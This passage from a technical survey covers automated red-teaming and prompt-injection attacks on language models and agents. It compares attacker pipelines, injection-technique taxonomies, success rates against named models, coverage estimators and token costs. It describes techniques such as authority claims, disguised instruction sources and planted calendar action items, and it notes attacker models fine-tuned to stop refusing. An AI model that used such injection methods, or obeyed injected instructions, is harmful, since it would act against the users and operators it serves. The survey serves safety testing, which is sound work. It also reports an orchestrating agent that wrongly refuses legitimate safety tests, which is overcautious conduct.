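fidelity = perplexity of real prompts / perplexity of generated prompts

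The language model here is GPT-2, fine-tuned on real conversations with chatbots. A fidelity of 0.5 means the generated prompts have twice the perplexity of real ones.

The table gives results for different attackers, all based on Gemma 3 27B, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target.

| Attacker | Policies covered | Average ASR | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
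| Untrained, steered towards real prompts | 8 | 12.6% | 176 | 0.498 |
| Untrained, told to avoid earlier topics | 8 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Trained on successful attacks | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on a more varied set of successes | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained on successes and natural wording | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained for all three | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

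The trade-off arises because the budget is fixed, so a prompt that tries a new topic or sounds like an ordinary user replaces one that repeats the best-known technique. Training the attacker on successful attacks covers four more policies but makes the attacks less varied and less natural. Removing near-duplicates from the training examples almost doubles the number of topics but covers one fewer policy. Adding training pairs that teach the attacker to prefer the more natural of two successful attacks raises fidelity but reduces the number of topics.

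The attacker trained for all three measures beats the untrained one on each, so a stronger attacker can improve them together. Hu and colleagues call their method Pareto-optimal, which means no measure can improve without another getting worse. Their results show several good compromises but can't rule out a better attacker.

Hu and colleagues suggest favouring coverage when discovering risks, diversity when producing training data, and fidelity when estimating how often real users would receive unsafe answers.

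Some of the training carries over to new policies. Training an attacker on only the nine policies already covered raised its ASR on other policies to two to four times the original level. Performance on those other policies fell when the attacker trained on more than 3,000 examples per policy, which suggests overfitting. The method also kept working as the target improved. After two rounds of training the target on the attacks and retraining the attacker on the new target, the average ASR had fallen from 48.4% to 39.4%, and the number of topics from 321 to 306.

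### AutoPI's sweep of injection techniques

Jailbreak-Zero works from a list of risks and lets the attacker use any technique. AutoPI (Damianakis and Psounis, November 2026) works through a list of techniques from PIAtlas, a taxonomy that groups prompt injections by how the injected text is constructed. The taxonomy's six classes include disguising the source of an instruction, making the instruction hard for filters to read, and applying social pressure.

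For each scenario, which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, AutoPI has up to three phases:

1. It can first try a fixed injection supplied by the benchmark.
2. The attacker writes one injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques.
3. The attacker rewrites each failed injection up to three times, keeping the same sub-technique and using the judge's explanation of the failure.

The search makes at most 1 + 132 + 396 = 529 attempts per scenario and stops at the first success. Damianakis and Psounis label the successful injections afterwards from their text alone, so a technique that AutoPI planned but didn't use isn't counted.

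AutoPI was compared with other systems on AgentDojo, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. PIMiner builds a library of strategies before the attack, and Climbing the Hill trains its attacker with reinforcement learning. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. It was measured with the adaptive attackers limited to the same amount of computation, but the coverage figures come from runs in which PIMiner and Climbing the Hill were allowed more.

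| Attacker | ASR per scenario | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed injection only | 10.4% | 5 | 5 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the fixed injection | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the full sweep but used far fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. AutoPI can be run either way, and the strategy with the higher attack success rate has the lowest coverage among the adaptive attackers.

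The coverage comparison favours AutoPI because the same taxonomy guides its search and scores the result. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also compared the attackers at 98 successes each. The full sweep still averaged the most techniques, at 22.9, but PIMiner was close behind with 20.4. On a measure of embedding distance that doesn't use the taxonomy, PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI across all scenarios, but AutoPI led on the scenarios that the fixed injection could not break.

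A technique with no recorded successes may still work. The full sweep never succeeded with three of the 34 techniques, but at least one rival attacker succeeded with each of those three, so all 34 worked for some attacker. AutoPI also tries some techniques late and stops as soon as it breaks a scenario, so its results may omit techniques that would have worked.

The full sweep broke only 6 of 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust target in the study, and the best rivals broke 5. The sweep covered nine techniques, compared with seven for Climbing the Hill. With so few successes, these differences are weak evidence that one attacker is better.

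Coverage matters for security because an attacker needs only one technique that works. Damianakis and Psounis cite tests by Google in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. It resisted in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique, so the general attacker had missed much of what that technique could do.

### ASPIRE's combinations

AutoPI works with scenarios that someone else has designed. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, October 2026) describes a pipeline from Google that designs its own. In *ASPIRE*, a vulnerability is a combination of a consequence, an injection method and an environment. An example is an unauthorised email (the consequence) caused by a fake action item (the method) in a calendar event (the environment). If the same method also works in a different environment, that counts as a second vulnerability.

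ASPIRE first examines the agent's tools and draws a graph of the routes by which outside content could lead to a harmful action. Two models then propose tests. The "explore" model looks for untested routes, and the "exploit" model repeats and extends promising ones. A third component writes the injection and an ordinary user request that should lead the agent to read it. Code checks whether the harmful action took place, and a language model helps interpret the agent's steps. ASPIRE then updates the graph with the results.

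He and colleagues tested each model separately, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the target.

| Search | ASR per test | Unique combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploiting achieves a higher ASR than exploring but finds fewer than a third as many combinations. The choice of measure also changes which defence looks best. On AgentDojo, PI-Guard lowered the ASR from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis note that MELON eliminated 18.8% of the unique combinations and PI-Guard only 12.5%.

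The 96 combinations can't be given as a share of all the combinations that would work, because ASPIRE invents many of the consequences and methods itself and no one knows the total. He et al. can calculate a share only for parts of the agent that they can list. They report successful attacks involving 98.4% of its tools and all of its environments.

They also report normalised entropy, which is higher when the vulnerabilities are spread more evenly across categories. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker, it was 0.775 for methods and 0.903 for consequences. With the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it was 0.768 for methods but only 0.593 for consequences. The smaller model used a similar mix of methods but kept causing the same few kinds of harm, which measuring the diversity of methods alone would not have shown.

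### How the brief steers the search

Attackers need to be told what to look for, whatever search method they use. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed in thirteen ways, including length, examples and definitions of harm. Some instructions told testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named a specific risk and its subcategories.

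In an experiment published in November, researchers adapted five real briefs to three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, making 45 versions. The least detailed version might name physical harm, the next might name loss of life, and the most detailed might name a particular weapon. The attacker, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts from each brief and refined them with PAIR. The targets were five open models, which gave 20,812 usable responses. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) per response at each level of detail.

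| Harm | Low detail | Medium detail | High detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

More detail lowered the attack success rate for two kinds of harm, but for psychological harm the most detailed brief had the highest rate. Each kind of harm had only one example at each level of detail, so the results may depend on those examples. Naming a weapon, for instance, may trigger a refusal that a vaguer request would avoid.

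Briefs with worked examples had an ASR of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Briefs that defined the harm had a lower ASR (15.1%) than those that didn't (18.7%). Feffer and colleagues caution that these features came with the original five briefs, so other differences between the briefs could explain the results. The main patterns recurred when they used a stronger commercial model as the attacker and as an additional target.

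In their statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, close to the 1.31 for a typical change of target. They conclude that coverage is largely a design decision, because an exercise can't rule out harms that nobody told the attacker to seek. The experiment supports this only indirectly, since it measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different risks they covered. It does show that two teams using the same target and attacker can get different results because they wrote different briefs.

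### Estimating what remains undiscovered

A coverage score does not measure failures missing from the list. Software testers have a similar problem with fuzzing, which sends a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to surveying insects in a rainforest. Ecologists never catch every species, but they can use the rare species in their sample to estimate how much they have missed.

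The simplest method is the Good–Turing estimate:

chance that the next observation is new ≈ species seen exactly once / observations

If a pipeline has recorded 500 successful attacks, each using one technique, and 60 techniques appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next success uses a new technique is 60/500, or 12%. This is the share of recorded successes that would have introduced a new technique if they had come last, because 60 of the 500 used a technique that appears nowhere else in the record.

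The 12% is the share of future successes that would use an unseen technique, not the share of techniques still unseen. It doesn't measure how harmful those techniques are. Each unseen technique is also almost certainly rare, since one that made up even 1% of successes would have had less than a 1% chance of not appearing in any of the 500.

The margin of error can be large. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound that holds for any set of frequencies if the N observations are independent. With 95% confidence, the error is at most

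1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / N)

For N = 500, that is about 23 percentage points, so the true chance could be anywhere from 0 to 35%. Guaranteeing an error below five points would take about 10,300 successes. The actual error is often smaller, because the bound covers the worst case.

Many attacks combine techniques, so the simple formula's estimate is too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) corrects this by counting the observations that contain at least one item seen only once. If the 60 rare techniques appeared in only 40 of the 500 attacks, the estimate would be 40/500, or 8%. In tests on real software, its median error was a fifth of the Good–Turing estimate's. The correction would matter for an attacker like PIMiner, whose successful injections in one of AutoPI's tests combined about five techniques each.

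Other formulas estimate how many species remain unseen. Researchers rarely know the true total for a real program, so they usually can't check these estimates. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to test twelve of the formulas for this reason.

### Why adaptive search breaks the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every observation is an independent draw from the same source. An attacker that learns from its results breaks this assumption, and the estimate can then be too high or too low.

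Suppose the pipeline in the example switches to reusing techniques it already knows. It records another 500 successes, finds no new technique, and repeats 50 of the 60 that it had seen only once. That leaves 10 techniques seen only once among 1,000 successes, so the estimate drops from 12% to 1%. Because the pipeline has stopped looking for new techniques, the lower figure doesn't indicate how many exist. A short sweep that tries each technique once raises the estimate, because by design it produces many techniques seen only once.

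An adaptive search can also become better at finding a particular failure. A fuzzer that keeps and modifies promising inputs can reach errors that its first random inputs had almost no chance of triggering. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk in adaptive campaigns. A tester who trusted them might stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. Böhme's 2018 experiments with an adaptive fuzzer had been more encouraging, with estimates becoming more accurate as the number of inputs grew. The 2021 paper proposes new estimators that account for the change over time, but they were developed for software, where a program can record exactly which code each input reached.

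In red-teaming, a labeller has to judge which technique each attack used. If it must choose from a fixed list, it will file new techniques under existing names and undercount the techniques seen only once. Estimates of how many techniques remain undiscovered depend on that count, so the labeller needs to be able to add categories.

A tester could avoid the sampling problem by setting aside part of the budget for an attacker that doesn't learn during the run. The untrained version of Jailbreak-Zero comes close, since it draws thousands of prompts from the same model with the same instructions. The formula depends on how often each technique recurs, so the tester would have to apply it before removing near-duplicates. The estimate would still cover only what that attacker would find if it continued in the same way. Changing the model or its instructions, or using a human attacker, could reveal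 techniques that the original attacker would almost never produce.

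## What coordination between models costs and gains

Coordination overhead is the resources a pipeline uses to pass work between stages instead of attacking the target. It includes the tokens that models use to plan, reread and check each other's output, and repair mistakes. It also includes failures between stages, such as when an attacker model refuses to write an attack or a review never reaches the model that needed it.

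Counting only calls to the target leaves out most of the computation that coordination requires. In *Learning to Coordinate*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) counted every token that any model read or wrote during an episode, which is one attempt at one goal with a limit of 8 million tokens. The table shows averages per episode, in millions of tokens, with Llama 3.1 70B as the target. Mixtral 8x7B wrote and revised the attacks in every method, and L2C is Xing and colleagues' system.

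| Method | ASR per episode | Target calls | Orchestrator | Attack writing | Target and judge | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 68.5% | 18.4 | 0 | 2.15 | 0.30 | 2.45 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 79.0% | 13.8 | 0.45 | 3.15 | 0.25 | 3.85 |
| AgenticRed | 82.5% | 11.5 | 1.65 | 3.72 | 0.23 | 5.60 |
| EvoSynth | 83.1% | 10.8 | 1.45 | 3.53 | 0.22 | 5.20 |
| L2C | 84.5% | 7.6 | 0.65 | 2.52 | 0.18 | 3.35 |

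EvoSynth made 41% fewer target calls than PAIR but used more than twice as many tokens. PAIR used about 133,000 tokens across all its models for every call to the target, and EvoSynth used about 481,000. The target and the judge together accounted for 12% of PAIR's tokens and 4% of EvoSynth's.

The extra tokens raised the success rate. They are worth using if the target is slow or expensive to query, or if it limits calls per day. If the target is cheap to query, a tester could use the same tokens for more attempts with a simpler method.

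### Systems that evolve the pipeline

EvoSynth and AgenticRed use so many tokens partly because they redesign the attack method. *Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes EvoSynth, a group of models that write attack algorithms as code. When an attack fails, the models rewrite the program that produced it, whereas PAIR would revise only the prompt. EvoSynth's reported ASR against Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 85.5%.

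EvoSynth develops programs for a particular request. *AgenticRed* instead looks for one workflow that works on any request. It starts with an archive of two human-designed systems and their success rates, then repeats these steps:

1. A designer model, GPT-5, reads the archive and writes several new red-teaming systems as code.
2. The pipeline runs each one on a few goals. Some faults, such as prompts that exceed the length limit, appear only at this point, and the designer receives the error messages and corrects the code.
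3. The system with the highest ASR goes on to a full test and joins the archive. The others are discarded.

Later systems also receive a record of failed prompts so they can avoid repeating them. Within six generations, the search found a system that succeeded on 96% of HarmBench goals against Llama 2 7B, up from about 50% for the better of the two starting systems. Systems designed against small open models also worked on newer commercial models, with attack success rates of 100% on GPT-5.1, 88% on GPT-5.2 and 48% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

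HarmBench's classifier both guided the search and scored the responses for these rates. Five people labelled 200 of the responses, and the classifier had flagged as harmful a quarter of those they considered harmless. The average StrongREJECT score against Llama 2 was 0.58, well below what one might expect from a 96% attack success rate but far above AutoDAN-Turbo's 0.12.

The search depends heavily on its designer and its starting point. With DeepSeek-R1 as the designer, the search never matched the earlier results. Without the stronger of the two starting systems, it stopped improving after the second generation. The designs also resembled each other. In one run, all ten generations used attack templates and genetic operators (combining and mutating earlier prompts), and eight suppressed common refusal phrases. The designer probably drew these techniques from published research, so a search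 over whole systems can narrow to a few techniques, as an attacker trained only on success can.

Searching for a design automatically takes a lot of computation because each candidate must be tested with a series of attacks. *Agent Against Agent* (2026), which covers prompt injection, rejects automatic design for this reason and uses a hand-designed agent, each part of which was tested by removing it. In the comparison by Xing and colleagues, AgenticRed used 18.5 billion tokens during development and EvoSynth used 15.2 billion. The table above does not include these tokens.

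### Learning to Coordinate

L2C, published in November 2026, changes the workflow while an attack is under way. Xing and colleagues represent the workflow as a graph. Each node is a job, such as planning an attack, reviewing a draft or writing the final prompt, and has its own instructions. The edges set the order of the jobs, and a separate list of "bindings" specifies which earlier outputs each job receives.

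The distinction between edges and bindings matters because one job can run after another without receiving its output. Suppose a reviewer finds that a draft has lost the original request, but the writer receives only the draft. The target then refuses, and the judge's verdict doesn't show that the writer never got the review. L2C records what each job received and produced, so the orchestrator can find the omission and add a binding that delivers the review next time.

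After each pass through the graph, the orchestrator sees this record, the target's response, the verdict and the number of tokens left. It has four choices:

- **Continue:** run the same workflow again and reconsider afterwards.
- **Refine:** rewrite the instructions for one or more jobs.
- **Restructure:** add or remove jobs, or change their order or what they receive.
- **Lock:** keep the workflow for the rest of the episode and stop calling the orchestrator.

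A locked workflow still passes new refusals to the attack writer, but it avoids repeated decisions about whether to change the workflow. Code checks every proposed change, for example to make sure no job depends on an output that doesn't exist yet.

The orchestrator is Mixtral 8x22B, which Xing and colleagues fine-tuned on two kinds of example. The first kind was a set of 300 demonstrations that taught it to write valid changes. To make the second kind, they stopped training runs after the first pass, tried different choices from the same point and continued each one five times. A choice became a training example if it raised the success rate without adding 5% or more to the cost, or cut the cost by more than 5% without lowering the success rate. They discarded any example whose label changed when they left out one of the five continuations. That left 296 decisions from 428 starting points: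 112 to continue, 84 to refine, 58 to restructure and 42 to lock.

The main test used 159 HarmBench behaviours with three episodes each. Xing and colleagues paired three models for the working jobs with two targets.

| Model doing the jobs | Target | EvoSynth | L2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 70B | 83.1%, 5.20m tokens | 84.5%, 3.35m |
| Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-5.4 | 76.5%, 5.85m | 78.0%, 3.75m |
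| Qwen3.5-4B | Llama 3.1 70B | 75.8%, 5.65m | 79.5%, 3.55m |
| Qwen3.5-4B | GPT-5.4 | 67.0%, 6.30m | 71.5%, 3.95m |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Llama 3.1 70B | 81.2%, 4.50m | 83.2%, 2.90m |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 | 74.2%, 5.05m | 76.8%, 3.25m |

L2C's ASR was 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points higher than EvoSynth's, and it used 35.6% to 37.3% fewer tokens. The token saving is the stronger result, because a gap of 1.4 points is about seven of 477 episodes and the published tables give no confidence intervals. The methods ranked in the same order on StrongREJECT scores, which were not used to guide the attacks, but L2C and EvoSynth were again close, at 0.698 and 0.674 in the first pairing.

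Some of the published figures can't be exact. No whole number of successes out of 477 gives EvoSynth's 83.1%. The judge's reported agreement rates with people, 91.5% and 93.5%, also can't come from the stated 100 responses per pairing. Dropped episodes or coarse rounding could explain this, but either would make a difference of one or two points even less certain.

EvoSynth also uses a lot of tokens for a baseline. To reach an ASR of at least 75% in the first pairing, L2C needed an average of 2.40 million tokens per episode, 27% fewer than the 3.30 million needed by AutoRedTeamer, the most token-efficient rival to reach that rate.

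These savings exclude L2C's development, which took 12.4 billion tokens and 18.5 hours of GPU time. Spread over all 2,862 episodes in the table, the development tokens come to 4.3 million per episode, more than the 3.5 million the average episode used. AutoRedTeamer took 6.8 billion tokens to develop but uses 0.5 million more per episode than L2C, so L2C would have to run about 11,200 episodes before its total was lower. L2C's total is lower than EvoSynth's from the first episode because EvoSynth used more tokens both in development and per episode.

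### What a fixed workflow achieves

Xing and colleagues removed parts of L2C to find out which decisions helped. They used Mixtral 8x7B for L2C's jobs and Llama 3.1 70B as the target. Every version began with the same workflow for a given goal and episode.

| Version | ASR | Tokens | Target calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full L2C | 84.5% | 3.35m | 7.6 |
| No locking | 84.3% | 4.25m | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator sees only the outcome | 81.5% | 4.40m | 10.5 |
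| Instructions can change, structure can't | 80.2% | 3.90m | 9.8 |
| Nothing can change | 77.8% | 4.15m | 11.4 |
| Orchestrator trained only to write valid changes | 77.2% | 4.55m | 12.1 |
| Untrained orchestrator | 75.0% | 4.85m | 13.2 |

A completely fixed workflow achieved 77.8%, so adapting it added 6.7 points, of which 2.4 came from rewriting instructions and 4.3 from changing the structure. The fixed version is a strong baseline because L2C had designed its workflow for the specific goal. A tester who wrote a single workflow for all goals might do worse.

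An untrained orchestrator did worse than a workflow left unchanged after the start. It lowered the attack success rate by 2.8 points and used 17% more tokens. Nearly 15% of its proposed changes were invalid, compared with 1.5% for the trained orchestrator. A version trained only to write valid changes proposed few invalid ones but still did no better than the fixed workflow, because it had not learned when changes help.

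Locking lowered token use by 21% and barely changed the attack success rate. Most of the benefit of adapting therefore seems to come early in an episode, and later decisions mainly use more tokens.

### When the attacker refuses or drifts

A pipeline can lose attempts before they reach the target, most obviously when the attacker model refuses to write the attack. In preliminary runs for *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) found that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, though the paper gives no sample size. Owiredu-Ashley therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 10,724 examples to create an attacker that would comply.

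This attacker then held 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, one for each combination of five goals and three targets (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2). Four ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round. The sample is too small to rank the targets.

Even the fine-tuned attacker refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini. The pipeline counted each refusal as a round in which Gemini had not failed, although Gemini had received no attack. Owiredu-Ashley describes the loss as three of ten possible turns, but the five Gemini conversations had 41 rounds, so about 7% were lost. If GPT-4 were the attacker, counting refusals this way would make almost any target look safe.

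Refusal rates vary widely between model families. Liu and colleagues checked thousands of the attacker's outputs after the self-play experiments in which one model plays both attacker and target.

| Model | Attacker's refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal training removed | 7.21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.04% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.11% |

Liu and colleagues attribute Llama's high rate to its general tendency to over-refuse. Sharing weights probably contributes, because training the model to refuse as a target can also make it refuse as an attacker. That would explain why the second Llama still refused 7% of the time, even though it refused very little at first. Separate attacker and target models avoid this problem but need more memory.

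Malformed output is easier to detect. A program that extracts a prompt from between two markers can't use a reply that leaves one out. Liu and colleagues reward both players for output that a program can split into reasoning and answer. Judges can also produce malformed output. In ADVERSA, Gemini's verdict broke off in two of about 336 judge calls, and a backup program recovered the scores but not the explanations.

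Drift is harder to notice because the output looks normal. In early ADVERSA runs of up to 30 turns, the attacker began to drift from its goal after about 15. By turns 20 to 30, it had stopped attacking and was thanking the target for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the attacker, trained only on single messages, picked up the target's polite tone from the growing transcript. The later experiment limited conversations to ten turns and told the attacker not to compliment the target or copy its tone.

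### Reliability in series

Small failure rates add up when an attempt has to pass through several stages. If each of n stages works with probability p, independently of the others, the whole chain works with probability pⁿ. At 95% per stage:

- Five stages: 0.95⁵ = 77%
- Eight stages: 0.95⁸ = 66%

For an eight-stage chain to work 95% of the time, each stage has to work 99.4% of the time. One weak stage can cause more failures than all the others combined. If the attacker refuses a quarter of requests, as Llama did, and four other stages each work 95% of the time, only 61% of attempts make it through the whole chain.

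These losses make the target look more robust than it is. If 40% of properly delivered attacks would succeed, a five-stage pipeline that counts every attempt would measure a 31% success rate. Testers should therefore separately report attempts that never reached the target, as ADVERSA does with its attacker's refusals.

Repeated attempts reduce the effect of failed stages. If each delivered attack has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time when every attack is delivered and 55% of the time when only 77% are.

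Retrying a failed stage helps much more, provided the pipeline can detect the failure. With one retry, a stage that works 95% of the time fails both tries only 0.25% of the time. Eight such stages all succeed 98% of the time, for about 5% more calls. Retrying works well for malformed output and open refusals. It doesn't help with an attack that has drifted or a review sent to the wrong place unless another stage checks for these errors, and that check uses tokens and can also fail.

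### When a filter pays for itself

A filter adds a coordination cost but should reduce other costs. In the simplest case, it lowers the total cost if checking a candidate costs less than the combined cost of a target call and a judgement, multiplied by the share of candidates the filter rejects.

This rule ignores the good attacks that a filter throws away. Let a be the cost of writing a candidate, f the cost of filtering it, t the cost of a target call and j the cost of a judgement. The filter rejects a share r of all candidates, including a share m of those that would have worked. Without the filter, each candidate costs a + t + j. With it, each costs a + f + (1 − r)(t + j), but only 1 − m as many succeed. The cost per success falls if

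f < r(t + j) − m(a + t + j)

The first term is the saving on calls. The second is the cost of replacing the lost attacks, which includes writing new ones.

Suppose writing a candidate attack costs 4 units, calling the target costs 10 and judging the response costs 2. A filter that rejects 25% of candidates before they reach the target saves an average of 3 units per candidate. If it also rejects 5% of the working attacks, replacing them costs 0.8 units per candidate, so the filter is worthwhile only if running it costs less than 2.2 units per candidate. If it rejects more than 19% of the working attacks, it isn't worthwhile even if it is free to run.

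In the PAIR runs by Xing and colleagues, each target call came with about 117,000 tokens of attack writing, 9,800 tokens for the target and 6,500 for the judge. A filter that rejected a quarter of the candidates before they reached the target would save about 4,100 tokens per candidate. Discarding just over 3% of the working attacks would cancel that saving, because replacements take so many tokens to write. In pipelines like this, a filter saves more tokens if it rejects a bad plan before the attacker writes the full prompt.

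The formula treats candidates as independent, which suits a one-way pipeline. In a search, a filter can also improve later attacks by keeping bad candidates out of the record, as TreeTeaming's consistency checker did, so a filter that fails the cost test can still be worth using for the successes it adds.

### Dreadnode's workflow-building agent

In most pipelines, a person chooses the stages and writes the code that connects them. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (May 2026), Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers describe an agent that does both. They work for Dreadnode, a security company whose platform runs the agent, so the paper partly describes their own product.

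The user describes a goal in ordinary language. The agent then chooses from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scorers, writes a Python script that combines them, runs it and summarises the results. The user can then ask for changes, such as an added transformation, without describing the target again, and can inspect and reuse the script.

In the paper's case study, the agent tested Meta's Llama Scout, an open model from April 2025, on 68 goals. It used TAP, a graph-based relative of TAP, and Crescendo, which escalates gradually over a conversation. It ran these both on their own and with four transformations, such as translation and role-play. In about three hours, it ran 674 attacks with 7,727 trials, and nobody had to write code.

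The paper's headline attack success rate is 85%, but only 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) ended in a full jailbreak. Another 20 partly succeeded and 253 were refused. The paper also gives rates of 96% to 100% for each of the three attack methods, which can't be shares of the same 674 attacks. The higher figures may count goals reached by at least one attack. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 was both attacker and judge.

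The case study shows that an agent can assemble and run a working pipeline, but gives little evidence that it chooses attacks well. Trying all three methods with all five options on every goal would take 1,020 attacks, so a short script could have covered everything the agent did with about 50% more attacks. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared the agent's choices with an expert's. The claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours comes from the company's experience rather than a timed comparison.

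The agent also adds another stage that can refuse. Dheekonda said in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that the orchestrating model sometimes declines to assemble legitimate tests on sensitive subjects, such as self-harm and chemical or biological weapons, because it treats the user's goal as harmful. A refusal by the orchestrator is worse than one by the attacker because it can remove a whole category of risk from the test instead of a single attempt.

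### Many specialised models or one strong agent

A pipeline of specialised models lets the tester use a small, cheap model for simple checks, an attacker that doesn't refuse, and a judge that doesn't share the attacker's blind spots. The tester can also evaluate or replace one stage without touching the others. But a single strong agent with tools, such as GPT-Red, has fewer handovers at which information can be lost, because it keeps its plan, its drafts and the target's replies in one context.

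No published experiment compares coordinated models with a single attacker in a loop while giving both the same model and the same number of tokens. Xing and colleagues come closest, since they gave every method the same token allowance and the same model for its working roles. L2C beat PAIR, the method closest to a single attacker in a loop, by 16 points against Llama 3.1 70B, but used 37% more tokens. PAIR didn't reach 75% at any of the allowances they tested, from 2 million to 8 million tokens.

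However, PAIR is a weak stand-in for a modern agent because it dates from 2023, can't run code and follows a fixed procedure. PAIR and L2C also had equal token allowances but did not use equal amounts. PAIR failed in 31.5% of episodes, and at most a tenth of all its episodes used more than 5.4 million tokens, so at least a fifth of its episodes ended in failure with a third or more of the allowance left. Some of L2C's lead might disappear if PAIR used its remaining tokens to start again.

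L2C's results also provide little evidence about specialised models, because one general-purpose model did all the working jobs under different instructions and only the orchestrator had special training. The experiment instead supports dividing the work into roles and controlling what information each role receives. This division also made the choice of model matter less. Replacing Mixtral with the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B lowered the ASR against Llama by 5.0 points for L2C, compared with 7.0 for PAIR and 7.3 for EvoSynth.

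In a simpler case of coordination, HACA's planner added a sixth model call to each attempt but needed so many fewer attempts than random choice that total calls per question fell by about 30%.

Other additions, such as L2C's untrained orchestrator and the fifth phase of AMT-X, were not worthwhile. A tester could start with an attacker, a target and a judge, then keep a new stage only if it finds more failures than extra attempts using the same number of tokens. A strong single agent would be a useful baseline for that test, with a separate judge so that the agent doesn't evaluate its own output.

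## The price of finding a failure

Testers count cost in at least five units, and an attack that looks cheap in one can be expensive in another.

| Unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Calls to the target | The work of the attacker, judge and orchestrator, and the length of each reply |
| Tokens | Price differences between models, and discounts for repeated text |
| Dollars | Staff time and, usually, the cost of building the pipeline |
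| Computing operations | Prices, and any model whose size is secret |
| Hours | How many machines or parallel requests the run used |

Target calls are a poor guide to computation, as PAIR's token counts showed, but they matter for another reason, which Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, point out: each one gives the provider another chance to notice the attack and intervene. They therefore reduce the credit for a success by

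0.2 × (extra calls / maximum extra calls)²

The formula gives 1 for a success on the first call and 0.8 for a success that uses the whole allowance. With Zephyr 7B as the target, PAIR had a limit of 20 calls, and its score fell from 60% to 48%, the largest possible reduction. Greedy Coordinate Gradient had a limit of 250 steps, but its score fell only from 53% to 45%. The formula appears to compare each attack with its own limit, so a higher limit brings no penalty.

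Papers also differ in which calls they count. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports an average of 7.9 queries per successful jailbreak, including calls to a model that repairs malformed output but excluding calls to the judges.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts the computing operations each attack uses, so attacks with different components can be compared. A model with N parameters uses about 2NL operations to process L tokens. An 8-billion-parameter target uses about 4 trillion operations to write a 250-token reply, while a judge of the same size uses about 32 trillion to read 2,000 tokens of instructions, request and reply.

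Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three attacks on Tulu 3 8B, an open model, with a limit of ten steps each. Reaching half the goals took an average of 26 trillion operations per goal with ready-made templates, 72 trillion with PAIR and 504 trillion with Greedy Coordinate Gradient. These totals are too low to fit the formula, by which a single judgement should take more than 26 trillion operations, so the ratios between them are probably more reliable. For closed models, whose size is usually secret, dollars are the more practical unit.

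### Cost per success

The simplest way to combine cost with success is

cost per success = average budget spent per goal / ASR per goal

An attack that makes 20 calls per goal and succeeds on 60% of goals uses about 33 calls per success. One that makes 60 calls per goal and succeeds on 90% uses about 67. The second attack's additional successes take about 133 calls each, because it makes 40 more calls per goal and gains 0.3 successes per goal.

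The average number of calls per success has to include calls made on goals the attack never reached. PAIR averaged about 58 calls per goal against GPT-4, or about 121 per success. Counting only the goals it reached gives an average of 23.7.

### Where AutoRISE's money went

*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, April 2026) reports its costs in unusual detail. In this system, a coding agent (Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6) edits the program that writes the attacks. The program then runs for five minutes, and three judges from different companies vote on each response. The agent keeps the edit if a combined score for success, diversity, novelty and coverage rises, and otherwise reverts it.

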